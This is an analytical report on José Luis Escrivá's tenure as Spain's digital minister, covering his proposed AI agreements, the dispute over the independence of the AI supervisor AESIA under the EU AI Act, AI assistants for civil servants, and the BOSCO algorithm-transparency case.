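# José Luis Escrivá on AI regulation and AI in Spain's public administration

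## The January 2024 proposal: an agreement on what machines may decide

### The minister and his ministry

José Luis Escrivá, born in Albacete in 1960, is a Spanish economist who ran his country's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from November 2023 to September 2024, while the European Union was completing its law on the technology. He began as a central banker at the Bank of Spain and the European Central Bank, and later became chief economist of the bank BBVA. He was president of AIReF, the independent authority that monitors Spain's public finances and evaluates its spending, for six years from 2014. He then served for almost four years as minister for inclusion, social security and migration under the Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. Sánchez put him in charge of digital policy on 21 November 2023 and added the civil service at the end of December. Escrivá left in early September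 2024 to become governor of the Bank of Spain, and Óscar López, until then Sánchez's chief of staff, succeeded him as minister.

Escrivá's post was new. Decrees of 20 November and 29 December 2023 created the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service. *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2024) divided it into three branches, each under a secretary of state: digitalisation and AI, telecommunications and digital infrastructure, and the civil service. Escrivá believed that no other government had put these fields under one minister. López later corrected him, saying that Norway had done it first and Spain was the first in the EU.

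Escrivá argued for joining them because he thought each would help the other. New technology would give officials better tools for serving the public. The administration already held large stores of data and documents, so it could try AI out in secure settings, win citizens' trust and give private firms tested examples to copy. But a bad public system spreads distrust in the same way. Teslem Andala Ubbi, a computer engineer and deputy for Sumar, the junior partner in the governing coalition, told him that this had already happened, because the state had delivered applications designed without their users in mind and people had found them useless.

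Escrivá also inherited a European law that was nearly finished. The AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state, sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do. It bans a few uses, including the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as sifting job applicants or assessing claims for public benefits, only under strict conditions, including record-keeping and human oversight. Some lower-risk uses must meet transparency rules; a chatbot, for instance, must make clear that it is a machine. The Act leaves most other uses alone. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, under Spain's presidency of the EU Council. When Escrivá told deputies on 29 January 2024 that "we already have a European regulation", the Parliament and the Council had not yet formally adopted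 it; they did so that spring.

### Three agreements and a boundary

He was speaking to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation of Congress, the lower house, in a three-and-a-half-hour session. According to the transcript of the Congreso de los Diputados (2024), he asked for three broad cross-party agreements, built "with this Parliament and in this Parliament". The first was on AI and its ethical use. The second was on the country's technological capacity, by which he meant connectivity, chips, cybersecurity, data centres, the audiovisual industry and digital skills. He left the third, on reform of the public administration, for another committee two days later.

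Escrivá offered two precedents from his previous ministry: the pension reform that grew out of the Toledo Pact (the standing parliamentary forum on pensions) and the minimum living income, which he recalled passing with no votes against. Both had led to a legal text that deputies could vote on. The agreement on AI had no text yet, and he did not say what form it would take.

Escrivá said that some uses of AI needed watching and others needed banning, but that in the end society had to decide "where the machines' sphere of decision ends" and where the exclusively human one begins. Unions, employers, consumer groups and charities would all have a say. He wanted Parliament to settle the matter because the change would outlast many legislatures. He expected a global dimension in addition to the existing European one, but said each country would keep "its own decisions and limits".

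Countries had some choices left to make, but fewer than this suggests. The AI Act itself fixes the list of prohibited uses and the categories of high-risk ones, and a national parliament cannot remove a use from either list. Escrivá acknowledged part of this later in the session, when he pointed out that an EU regulation needs no national law to transpose it and that the national task would mainly be to assess high-risk uses. A member state may still restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more tightly than the Act does, and may give workers stronger protection against AI that their employers use. Andala had named these two fields, biometric surveillance and control at work, as places where she wanted Spain to go further. Escrivá's answer about transposition was correct, but it left out these national options, which were the best material available for the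 debate he was proposing.

He also gave no example that afternoon of a decision he would keep from machines. He came closest when he described AI in public offices as a tool for helping officials do their job, which suggests that officials should be in charge but does not specify which decisions only they should make.

### Six lines of work on AI

Escrivá listed six lines of work under the first agreement. The first was computing, because he expected the countries with the fastest computers to gain the most from AI. Spain had the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, whose new supercomputer, MareNostrum 5, had just started up, and he wanted to open this kind of computing capacity to industry as well as universities.

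Escrivá then turned to data and texts, above all in Spanish. Existing models learn largely from the internet, with what he called an Anglo-Saxon slant. He proposed adding layers of Spanish material to them, drawing on bodies such as the Royal Spanish Academy and the National Library. He wanted to do the same for Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian through four projects already under way, rather than build a separate model for each language.

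The third line, talent, built on some 260 research projects that had already received about €500 million. The fourth, industrial uses, contained the most programmes. These included €105 million for projects involving 217 companies, €50 million for "AI missions" in farming, health and energy, and €125 million for joint projects among the regions. They also included the Kit Digital, a scheme of about €3 billion that pays for digital tools in small firms. Escrivá planned to extend it to AI and to companies with up to 250 employees. The slides he showed, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Comparecencia de Líneas Generales* (2024), put the share of Spanish micro-businesses using AI at only 4.6 per cent. A further fund, Next Tech, was to mobilise up to €4 billion for young technology companies, because Escrivá thought Europe had less appetite for venture capital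 than the United States.

The fifth line was AI in the public sector, with uses in health care, paperwork and answering citizens' questions. The sixth was to give AI "a humanist face". Here Escrivá again said that the country had to agree on which uses were prohibited and which were "critical", his usual word for high-risk. The slide for this line showed declarations of digital rights, a trial scheme for responsible AI in the administration and a role for AESIA, Spain's new AI supervisor. Escrivá described the agreement as a choice for the whole of society, but it was the least worked-out part of the programme, and the slide included no timetable for it or list of questions to settle.

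### The economic case

Escrivá told deputies that the growth of technology jobs was a reason to act quickly. Spain had created 1.4 million jobs since 2020, he said, and 300,000 of them, about one in five, were in technology. Since the start of the pandemic, total employment had grown by 8 per cent, employment in scientific and technical professions by 16 per cent, and employment in information and communications by about three times the overall rate. He thought this helped explain why Spain was growing faster than its neighbours.

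The figures show that the sector was growing quickly, but they provide little evidence about AI because most of that growth came before generative AI (which produces text, images or code on request) was widely used. They also cannot be used to separate the effect of public programmes from that of other changes after the pandemic.

For productivity he cited stronger evidence, studies he described as randomised controlled trials and "very solid". His slides listed three. In the first, 5,179 customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour. In the second, 444 professionals using ChatGPT became 37 per cent more productive and cut their time by 80 per cent. In the third, 758 consultants completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality than a control group. According to the slides, AI could also add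 half a percentage point to growth within five years.

The studies are real and found large gains, but the slides described them carelessly. The customer-service study relied mainly on the staggered introduction of the tool, which is good evidence but not a randomised trial. In the ChatGPT experiment, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT, the time taken fell by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 37 per cent. The 80 per cent on the slide looks like a misreading of that 0.8. Within the hour the Socialist spokesman, Rojo Blas, repeated the figure, telling the committee that AI cut waiting times by 80 per cent.

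The slides left out a finding from the consultants' study that matters more for Escrivá's own question. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were markedly less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. People do not reliably notice when a task is beyond the machine's abilities, which is a practical reason to decide in advance which judgments to leave to it.

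### Objections and replies

Mario Cortés Carballo, speaking for the conservative People's Party (PP), said the plan repeated parts of the government's existing digital agenda "as if it were something new", although the state secretariat for AI was already four years old. He said Spain had never had so much money for digitalisation or such poor results. His party had backed the government on telecommunications, audiovisual services and start-ups, and he said it was willing to do so again if the minister was rigorous.

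The word stung Escrivá, a former head of AIReF. He replied that serious evaluation takes years and should be left to independent evaluators, and that Germany was only just finishing its assessment of labour reforms from 2003 to 2005. He also argued that Spain was in good time, because although AI might be decades old, chatbots had brought it into general use only about a year earlier and more specific applications were just beginning.

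Cortés was right about most of the spending, which Escrivá presented as building on earlier commitments, but the call for a national decision on limits was new. Cortés also made the stronger case on evaluation. He asked for the indicators that each programme must already have, and said that only 75,000 Kit Digital projects had reached validation for payment, against the 325,000 or so that the government advertised. Escrivá did not address that figure. He again cited the 300,000 jobs and called the employment data "deafening". A raw job count was a weak reply from a minister who had just spent several minutes defending control groups and slow, careful methods.

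Vox, the party to the right of the PP, objected that too many Spaniards lacked digital skills. Its spokesman, Fernández Hernández, cited a report by the ministry's own observatory, which found that 64 per cent of Spaniards had at least basic skills, but only 27 per cent of those aged 65 to 74. He argued that debating AI before fixing this would create first-class and second-class citizens. Escrivá answered that the figures could be read optimistically or pessimistically, questioned how recent they were and said that no advanced country had closed the gap. He said nobody yet knew which measures worked best, so he wanted to test them one at a time against control groups, as he had done with 34 pilot projects at the inclusion ministry. López later told the committee that 66 per cent of the population had basic skills, ten points above the European average, though that still left a third who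 could be shut out of services designed for people who are online.

The regional parties wanted to help run the policy. Sagastizabal, of the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV), complained that projects were already designed when they reached the regions, which could only carry them out, and that languages other than Spanish had received €7.5 million from a €1.1 billion language programme. Calvo Gómez, of the Catalan party Junts, noted that EU law lets a state name more than one supervisor and proposed a role for Catalonia's audiovisual council. Álvaro Vidal, of the Catalan Republican Left (ERC), called the plan a magnificent letter to the Three Kings, who bring Spanish children presents in early January, and regretted that it was already late January. He asked whether the minister would revive the joint committee on electronic administration, in which the state and the regions are supposed to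 coordinate.

Escrivá was at his most accommodating here, though he conceded no powers. He said he believed in federal states, with Canada and Australia as his models, and promised to review how the money had been distributed across the country. On languages, he replied that the state had spent only about €20 million on Spanish texts and data, and that regions should contribute their own money. He admitted that he had no firm opinion on how regulators should be designed and invited more discussion. He also admitted that he had not known the joint committee existed, which drew a comparison with the British comedy *Yes Minister*.

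### What became of the agreement

In his speech, Escrivá left the decision to Parliament. The same day, his department, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, issued a press note, *Escrivá propone tres grandes consensos* (2024), which instead described a forum with civil society to settle the uses and limits of AI. Members of Parliament were invited to join. It is unclear whether the forum ever met, and there is no sign that Parliament debated the limits before he left office. The government adopted a national AI strategy in May 2024, but through the Council of Ministers rather than Parliament.

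López appeared before the same committee on 16 October 2024 and promised to continue along Escrivá's path (Congreso de los Diputados, 2024). He kept all three of Escrivá's headings, and the AI strategy now had €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. His plans included ALIA, an open model with more than 20 per cent of its training in Spanish and Spain's other official languages, against about 5 per cent in existing models, and money to upgrade MareNostrum 5. Álvaro Vidal saw few differences between López and the previous minister.

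Escrivá had promised to bring a cybersecurity law to Congress before the end of the year, but López was still asking for help with a future bill. Álvaro Vidal asked again about the joint committee on electronic administration, which he said had not functioned for some time. Calvo Gómez reminded López that Escrivá had offered her a debate on the design of Spain's regulators and that it had never happened. That offer was separate from the one to debate the limits of AI, but neither debate seems to have taken place.

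López called Escrivá's three "agreements" "axes", a term for the lines of a government programme. He spoke of "technological humanism", rights and the need to govern AI. He asked for cross-party consensus on cybersecurity, but when he presented his plans for AI he did not ask Parliament to set limits on what machines may decide.

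## Supervision and international rules: the dispute over AESIA and the Santa Fe speech

Spain had to design its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, around a draft of the EU's AI Act. The budget law of December 2021 provided for the agency only eight months after the European Commission had proposed the Act. The government approved the agency's statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023), in August 2023, about three months before negotiators agreed on the Act. AESIA, which has its seat in A Coruña, was the first agency of its kind in the EU.

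### Did the supervisor have to be independent?

The statute places AESIA under the ministry. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI presides over the agency and its governing council, and the council appoints the director on the president's proposal. Cortés, the PP's spokesman, criticised this arrangement in the committee session of 29 January 2024. According to the Congreso de los Diputados transcript, he said that AESIA was still undeveloped and that European law called for an independent body, whereas Spain had a dependent one "in which you appoint the director general".

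Escrivá first said that AESIA "does not have to be independent" and told Cortés to check the regulation. Within a few sentences, he said that it did not need to be completely independent and that the matter was open to debate. As a former head of an independent agency, he had "a certain sympathy" for that model, but he insisted that the law did not require it. He also pointed out that Spain had set AESIA up before it knew the European rules.

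The final text of the Act contradicts his first answer and largely supports his second. *Article 70*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information site on the law, requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Their members must also avoid any action incompatible with their duties, in order to protect the objectivity of their work, according to *Recital 154* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Independence is therefore a legal duty, but the article governs how an authority acts. It does not specify who may appoint the director or forbid a government to keep the agency inside a ministry. EU data-protection law is much stricter, requiring "complete independence" and barring the authorities from taking instructions from anyone.

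Escrivá's flat denial would have been more accurate in 2021, when the Commission's original proposal required only objectivity and impartiality. Negotiators added the word "independently" later, in talks that Spain helped to finish.

For some high-risk uses, though, Cortés was right. Article 74 of the Act restricts who can supervise biometric systems in policing, border control and justice, and other AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum, the courts and elections. The supervisor must be a data-protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for authorities overseeing police data, including complete independence. AESIA could hardly meet those conditions with a member of the government's team as its chair.

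Neither man drew this distinction in committee. Cortés treated independence as a single requirement for the whole agency, and Escrivá rejected it in the same general terms. Yet the state is most likely to be the one inspected in the uses under the special rule, so these were the hardest cases for a minister defending a supervisor within his own department. Cortés's complaint also had a practical basis that did not depend on the wording of the Act, because the secretary of state who presided over the supervisor was also responsible for spending public money on AI and would want the projects to succeed.

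### Learning first, supervising later

Escrivá said AESIA first had to build up analytical skills and methods so that it could supervise later. The subject was complex, he said, and the civil service lacked some of the specialists the agency needed, so it would have to attract them. He also wanted it to assess AI's potential and to explain the technology and its risks to citizens "so that people can judge them". He said AI was in fashion and the media were bombarding everyone with information about it, and that an objective institution with enough analysts could help to clear things up.

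Two officials who prepared the agency, Artero Muñoz and Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, described the same sequence in *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, with a centre of reference and analysis coming before supervision. Artero Muñoz was head of communications at the secretariat for AI, and Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez was in charge of the AESIA project. They also expected the agency to boost Spain's leadership and competitiveness in AI, which is not usually a supervisor's role.

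There was a good case for starting this way in January 2024, when none of the Act's duties applied yet. The agency would also need expertise, since Article 70 requires permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. But Escrivá did not say how long the first stage would last or how anyone would know it was over. Without such a test, an agency can publish guidance for years and claim it is still preparing to supervise.

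Sumar wanted AESIA to be more assertive from the start. Andala wanted stricter Spanish rules on biometric surveillance and monitoring at work, and asked for the agency and the ministry to lead that effort. Escrivá replied that countries would have discretion mainly in assessing high-risk uses, which would have left both subjects largely to the supervisor's judgment.

Live facial recognition by the police in public places shows why that would not have been enough. The Act bans it except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and even then a country must first pass a law that allows it. At work, the Act prohibits systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats many systems for monitoring or evaluating staff as high-risk. Legislators have to decide whether to allow the police use or protect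 workers further, because an agency cannot make those choices by assessing one system at a time.

Andala had also asked how citizens and independent experts would take part in AESIA, and which of its governing bodies existed. Escrivá did not answer either question. When he addressed her again later in the session, he said only that he had already replied about risky uses.

### Promotion and supervision in one strategy

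The ministry made the agency part of a larger plan, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024, which the Council of Ministers approved on 14 May. The strategy added €1.5 billion to the €600 million that the government had already mobilised. The first of its three aims was to strengthen the computing power, sustainable data storage, language models and talent that AI development depends on. The second was to spread the use of AI in companies and the public administration. The third was to develop transparent, responsible and "humanist" AI, mainly through AESIA.

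Most of these elements were already in Escrivá's January programme. The strategy turned them into an argument that promotion and regulation belong together. The state would help firms and offices adopt AI, and a visible supervisor would give people reasons to trust it. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), the slides from the agency's presentation in A Coruña in June, described the agency as fundamental to gaining the benefits of AI while minimising the risks, and said that the uncertainties around AI called for a broad social consensus.

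The argument is plausible, since a hospital or a bank may hesitate to buy a system if nobody can tell it which rules apply. It is weaker when promotion and supervision conflict, for example if AESIA had to stop a project funded under the same strategy. A more independent agency would have made the promise of trust more credible, so Cortés's objection and Escrivá's own "sympathy" both supported greater independence.

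### The speech in Santa Fe

Escrivá presented this combination abroad two weeks later at the Spain-United States Forum in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The annual meeting, hosted alternately by the two countries, dealt with AI, cybercrime and the ecological transition. Escrivá gave the closing speech in the debate on AI. The ministry's press note, *Escrivá aboga por una IA transparente y abierta* (2024), quotes him as advocating AI that is "centred on humans and oriented towards their rights" and "transparent and open". He cited as examples of good practice the AI Act, to which the EU Council had given final approval about ten days earlier, and Spain's new strategy.

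He urged countries to prepare in four fields: supercomputing, data centres, language models with the texts to train them, and talent. These fields made up the strategy's first axis. He also promoted ALIA, the government's planned family of language models, as a tool for every country where people speak Spanish or Spain's other official languages, including the United States.

In the ministry's account, Escrivá did not distinguish between two meanings of "open". It can mean that anyone may download and adapt a model, as the government intended with ALIA, or that outsiders can find out how a system reaches its decisions. A freely available language model can still be very hard to explain. The AI Act mostly concerns the second meaning. It requires documentation and information for users but does not oblige companies to publish their models.

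His main international proposal was for bilateral forums, the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 to build consensus and secure "global minimum standards on AI", to avoid fragmented approaches and gaps in regulation. The English version of the note, *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024), adds nothing about what those standards should contain or who should enforce them.

A common minimum would have been a more modest and realistic goal than getting the United States to copy the AI Act. The United States had no comparable federal law and relied heavily on voluntary commitments by companies. The OECD and UNESCO had already issued principles on AI, but these were not binding. The forums he listed did not include the Council of Europe, which had adopted the nearest thing to a binding minimum on 17 May 2024. This was a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which both the United States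 and the EU signed that September. It binds the countries that ratify it but leaves them wide discretion over private companies.

Santa Fe was also a natural place to address the common American objection that Europe regulates too much, but the ministry's account contains no direct reply to it. Escrivá answered it implicitly by presenting the Act and the investment plan together and then visiting the headquarters of Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on the same trip. Responsible AI was on the agenda of those meetings, along with chips, data centres and cloud storage.

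This shows that a government can regulate and invest at the same time, but not that the rules are cheap to follow, which is what the critics dispute. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a version of their case in a report for the European Commission on Europe's competitiveness. He named the AI Act among the rules whose complexity could hold back European technology firms. Common minimum standards would help with part of the problem, but only if they were close enough to the European rules that a company could build a product once and sell it in several countries.

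Since then, Spain has done better at attracting international institutions than at obtaining common rules. The United Nations has opened an AI governance laboratory in Valencia, and its independent scientific panel on AI held its first meeting in Madrid in April 2026. The panel assesses evidence but does not set standards. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

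### From agency to enforcement

AESIA opened in A Coruña in February 2025, five months after Escrivá had left the ministry. Its director, Alberto Gago, described its work to the same congressional committee on 30 April 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). He put monitoring first among its tasks. It also runs training courses and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out how to apply the Act under official guidance. By then it had published sixteen guides to the Act's technical duties, with English translations, and answered more than 700 queries from citizens and companies in a year. Its staff sat on more than twenty working groups of the EU's AI Office.

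This is close to what Escrivá had described in 2024. The results Gago counted were guides and queries, which belong to the stage of learning and explaining. He gave no figure for inspections when he set out the agency's lines of work. AESIA had also partly answered Andala's question about outside experts by then. On 9 April it presented an Ideas Lab with an advisory committee of about thirty experts, who will study AI in relation to women, minors, disinformation and work, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). The experts can propose initiatives, but their advisory committee does not make the agency independent.

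Full enforcement also requires a Spanish law. The Act sets maximum fines, but each country must set its own system of penalties and assign supervisory duties. The cabinet first approved a draft in March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure for it (ESMARTCITY, 2025). The draft also covered the labelling of deepfakes.

To assign supervisors, the draft followed the Act's distinction between ordinary and especially sensitive uses. It assigned biometric, policing and border systems to the data-protection agency, court systems to the governing council of the judiciary, and election systems to the Central Electoral Board. AESIA would supervise most of the rest. This was a sensible way to resolve the dispute of January 2024, because it kept a ministry agency from overseeing uses that require a fully independent supervisor. But all these bodies belonged to the central state, so the division did little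 to meet Junts's request for a role for Catalonia's audiovisual council. Financial supervisors would oversee AI in their own sectors. The Bank of Spain, with Escrivá as its governor, would check the AI that lenders use to judge whether a customer can repay.

The urgent procedure took more than fourteen months to produce a bill. The cabinet sent it to Congress on 26 May 2026, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) said the bill would provide for human supervision and trustworthy use of AI. It also contains rules for sandboxes and measures to help companies comply. La Moncloa's slides for the announcement, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), again present innovation as compatible with regulation and list AESIA among Spain's achievements.

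By this time the text had become an organic law, the type the constitution requires for matters such as fundamental rights. It therefore needs an absolute majority in Congress, at least 176 of the 350 deputies, which the governing parties do not have on their own. Escrivá had wanted broad agreement on AI as a matter of principle, but his successor needs other parties' votes to pass the law. On 8 June Congress sent the bill to the committee in which Escrivá and Cortés had argued, with amendments due by 30 June (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). Congress's documentation service issued a dossier on the bill in August (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), and there is no sign that deputies had passed it by early December.

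The European timetable has changed too. The Act entered into force in August 2024, its bans applied from February 2025, and most of the high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. According to the compliance firm GLACIS (2026), by March 2026 both the Parliament and the Council favoured fixed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of the Act by 27 July 2026 and probably kept these dates, since both institutions had wanted them. It did not change the duty of independence in Article 70.

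## AI in the civil service: assistants for officials and open algorithms

Escrivá presented the third of his agreements, on reform of the public administration, to the Congress committee on finance and the civil service on 31 January 2024. He started with the shortage of staff, saying that 60 per cent of public employees would retire within ten years and that almost 70 per cent of civil servants were over fifty, according to the Congreso de los Diputados transcript. The slides he showed the Senate on 21 March, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Comparecencia de Líneas Generales en la Comisión de Función Pública* (2024), put retirements at almost 60 per cent in eight years. The central administration had already shrunk between 2013 and 2018, when it lost about 7,400 people a year and took on about 2,100.

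Escrivá wanted to fill these posts by recruiting people, not with machines, and he pointed to Denmark and Sweden, where public employment is about ten points higher relative to the private sector. AI would take over mechanical tasks so that officials could concentrate on the rest. In the Senate he said that generative AI should accompany public employees and not replace them, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Escrivá propone transformar la administración con consenso apoyándose en la inversión* (2024).

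### An interpreter at the counter

He also described a problem with language. In his previous post he had listened to call-centre conversations and read online exchanges between citizens and the administration. People asked about a benefit or a residence permit in their own words, and officials answered with the terms and tools they had. He compared the result to a "broken telephone". He accepted that formal letters sometimes need legal wording, because they grant rights and auditors later check them, but he thought the administration could still explain itself in words people understood.

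His remedy was an AI assistant for officials, which he called a "copilot". Developers would first train a model on these failed conversations so that it learned how everyday questions correspond to official procedures. When a citizen called or wrote, the assistant would help the official work out what the person needed. The official would then use the assistant's information to answer or to direct the person to the right office. Escrivá had justified this last step two days earlier by saying that the rules are complex and that the official who receives a citizen "does not have to know everything" (Congreso de los Diputados transcript, 29 January).

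That is a good argument for the tool, but officials who do not know a rule are badly placed to notice when the assistant gets it wrong. A wrong answer about a deadline can make someone lose a benefit, which is more serious than a morning wasted at the wrong office. Under the law, using AI to assess a benefit claim is high-risk, while using it to explain a procedure or suggest an office usually is not. An official can move from one to the other in a sentence, and Escrivá did not say how the assistant would avoid the high-risk use.

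On 29 January he told deputies that he had tried AI for programming and been pleasantly surprised, although he had to adapt the code afterwards. Some companies had told him that 30 or 40 per cent of the code they generated with AI needed little or no correction. This experience does not show that an assistant would be equally safe for officials answering the telephone, because they cannot test an answer the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

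Escrivá also thought AI could sort incoming documents, remove personal details from records and make official prose easier to read. The ministry was already experimenting with "clear and easy language" software that suggested better wording to officials as they wrote. He thought anonymised clinical records could help doctors diagnose illness earlier. He also planned pilot service centres that would use AI, mainly for areas losing population and for people with special needs.

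*Escrivá propone un consenso sobre la transformación de la administración* (2024), a note on the January session by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, describes a plan to go beyond assistants and apply generative AI to government decision-making. A single dashboard would bring together budgets, contracts, procedures and the effects of policies. The Senate note also mentions strategic planning. An error in a generated analysis could affect far more people than a wrong answer at a public service counter. Ministers would presumably still take the decisions, but the ministry's note does not explain how they would check the analysis.

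### Pilots, and who would approve them

On 31 January Escrivá gave another reason for beginning with pilots in the public sector. They would help test the limits that AI needed, "where human decision begins" and the machine's ends. Two days earlier he had left those limits to society and Parliament. The two methods can work together. A trial can measure how often officials correct an assistant, or whether citizens get a faster answer, but it cannot settle whether even a machine that makes few mistakes should be allowed to refuse someone a benefit.

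By March the ministry had a procedure for its own AI models. Departments would propose uses through a permanent, central process, and a report to the government's committee on information technology would help set priorities. A laboratory called GobTechLab, funded with €10 million of European recovery money, would develop the first applications. A new public body with specialist staff would later take over. AESIA would certify the results. The models were to be open and to work in Spain's official languages.

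This was more concrete than anything Escrivá had said about the limits of AI in general. Certification before use was a sensible safeguard, because a program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of files before anyone complains. The weakness was again that AESIA sat inside the ministry, so the ministry would in effect be certifying its own models.

In the slides, the ministry also promised to consult and negotiate with unions, employers and citizens about the design and effects of each project, and to publish quarterly progress reports. The timetable began with a framework document in March, followed by working groups and a public consultation, and ended with use in the laboratories in the last quarter of 2024. Escrivá left the ministry before the last stage began.

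### The wider reform

AI took up only a small part of either appearance. Escrivá spent more time on how the state hires, promotes and supervises people. He wanted to abolish the replacement rate, a rule that ties new recruitment to the number of people leaving, because it reproduces the existing workforce when the work is changing. Many job descriptions dated from the 1980s. He proposed adding a layer of professions and skills to the traditional civil service corps, so that someone in public procurement, for example, could rise through six levels by demonstrating their skills. He did not connect this directly with AI, but describing a post by its tasks makes it easier to see which ones a tool could take over.

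He also complained that Spanish administration requires prior authorisation for almost everything, including minor decisions, which had bewildered him as head of AIReF and again as a minister. He said managers should have more freedom within set limits and answer for the results afterwards. The plan for AI, by contrast, required approval in advance. That difference is defensible, since the state can hold a manager responsible for a poor decision, but a citizen may never learn that a program was at fault.

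The government planned to turn the general secretariat for digital administration, which had moved from one ministry to another, into an agency with more freedom to develop technology and save money across departments. Escrivá also told the Senate that in 2024 he would amend article 14 of the law on administrative procedure to make clear that nobody needs an appointment to deal with the administration.

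González Bella, of the opposition PP, doubted that Escrivá could deliver. She offered her party's help but said that his promises of digital improvement at Social Security had ended in unanswered telephones and appointments that were impossible to get. She recalled that three unions had jointly called it a "hostile administration". Escrivá dismissed this as anecdotal and replied that Social Security had received 1.2 million visits without an appointment in the previous year. That figure does not include people who gave up trying to get help, which was her point.

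Rivera, of Sumar, supported the reform but reminded Escrivá of the digital divide in rural areas and the need for face-to-face service. Escrivá agreed that many people had no substitute for face-to-face service. The best argument for an assistant that helps officials, rather than a chatbot that replaces them, is that people who never go online can still benefit from it.

Del Valle, of Vox, himself a public official, said he had heard governments promise the same reforms for forty years and called the minister's speech an academic lecture. He said a trial of performance assessment among government lawyers in Cantabria had produced only bad feeling and lower output. Escrivá replied that other public bodies, including the European Central Bank, assessed performance successfully once they had set explicit objectives. In the Senate, the PP focused on staff numbers. Its spokeswoman, Inmaculada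 Hernández, warned that the state's administration was being dismantled in Catalonia, as the PP (2024) reported the same day.

The union federation CCOO, which represents staff in Escrivá's own ministry, had asked to meet him on 1 February, the day after his appearance in Congress. After a meeting with the undersecretary, CCOO wrote in *Primera reunión con la Subsecretaria* (2024) that the ministry had neglected to inform and consult staff representatives while it was being set up. By May the union was describing "paralysis and bewilderment" in *Parálisis y desconcierto en el Ministerio de Transformación Digital y Función Pública* (2024). These complaints were about management, not AI, but they made his promise to negotiate every AI project with the unions harder to believe.

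### Would the algorithms be open?

On 31 January, Legarda, of the PNV, asked whether the central administration's algorithms would be open or closed. He said that a ministry he did not name, which used AI for some of its work, had debated this in the previous legislature and chosen to keep its algorithms closed. Security systems that predict risks about people were also closed to those they might affect.

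Legarda argued that an algorithm can be biased without anyone intending it, and that people cannot always supervise automated decisions. Knowing how the algorithm works gives people one way to challenge such a decision. Someone who is told only that they were refused can dispute the outcome, but will struggle to show that the same fault affects other people. He asked for a general rule that would cover every kind of AI.

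Escrivá said he agreed completely. He said the general criterion in Europe and Spain was that such systems should operate "with absolute transparency and in open source, of course". There might be exceptions, for example in security, and the government would review them. Citizens had to know when AI was involved, how far the algorithm had gone and where the official's decision began. He thought openness would give public uses of AI an advantage over private ones and make people trust them more.

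This went further than the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems but does not make public bodies publish their source code. Spanish law allowed administrations to declare their software open source but did not generally require it. Escrivá was therefore announcing a new policy, although he spoke as if it were already the rule.

Later in the session he was more cautious about transparency. Del Valle had said that the government was ignoring more than 1,200 decisions of the Transparency Council, the body that hears complaints when the administration refuses to release information. Escrivá answered that the council needed stronger powers to audit public bodies. He added that people might be requesting some information that the state should not share, an argument that officials could also use to refuse a citizen's request for a program's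 code.

### BOSCO and the sick-leave model

BOSCO is a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked for the program's technical documents and code because it believed BOSCO was turning away people who were entitled to the discount. Escrivá headed neither the Ministry for Ecological Transition, which was responsible for BOSCO, nor the Ministry of Industry, where a technical unit ran it.

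The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) recounts the dispute in its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). In February 2019 the Transparency Council ordered the release of the specifications and test results but not the code. A court rejected Civio's challenge in December 2021, and the National High Court rejected its appeal on 30 April 2024, three months after Escrivá's promise.

The lower courts relied first on intellectual property, holding that the state could own it like anyone else. They also accepted the argument of the Ministry of Industry's head of information technology that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown flaw and reach databases containing people's income, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence. The state's lawyer argued that BOSCO was only a tool in a procedure that ended in an ordinary administrative decision, which citizens could challenge.

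The security concern was serious because the program was connected to sensitive records. It was a reason to repair the flaws and protect the databases, but not to keep everyone outside the administration from seeing how the program applied the eligibility rules. The argument about ordinary appeals did not address Legarda's point. A household can contest its own refusal, but without the code it may not discover that the program misapplies the law to everyone in the same situation.

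Escrivá's promise did not change the state's position. Civio took the case to the Supreme Court, which agreed in November 2024 to hear it. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argues that the government was using intellectual property as an excuse. The Transparency Council withdrew from the case, but the state's lawyer continued to oppose releasing the code. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio proposed a narrower alternative, access to only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the code's criteria with those in the law.

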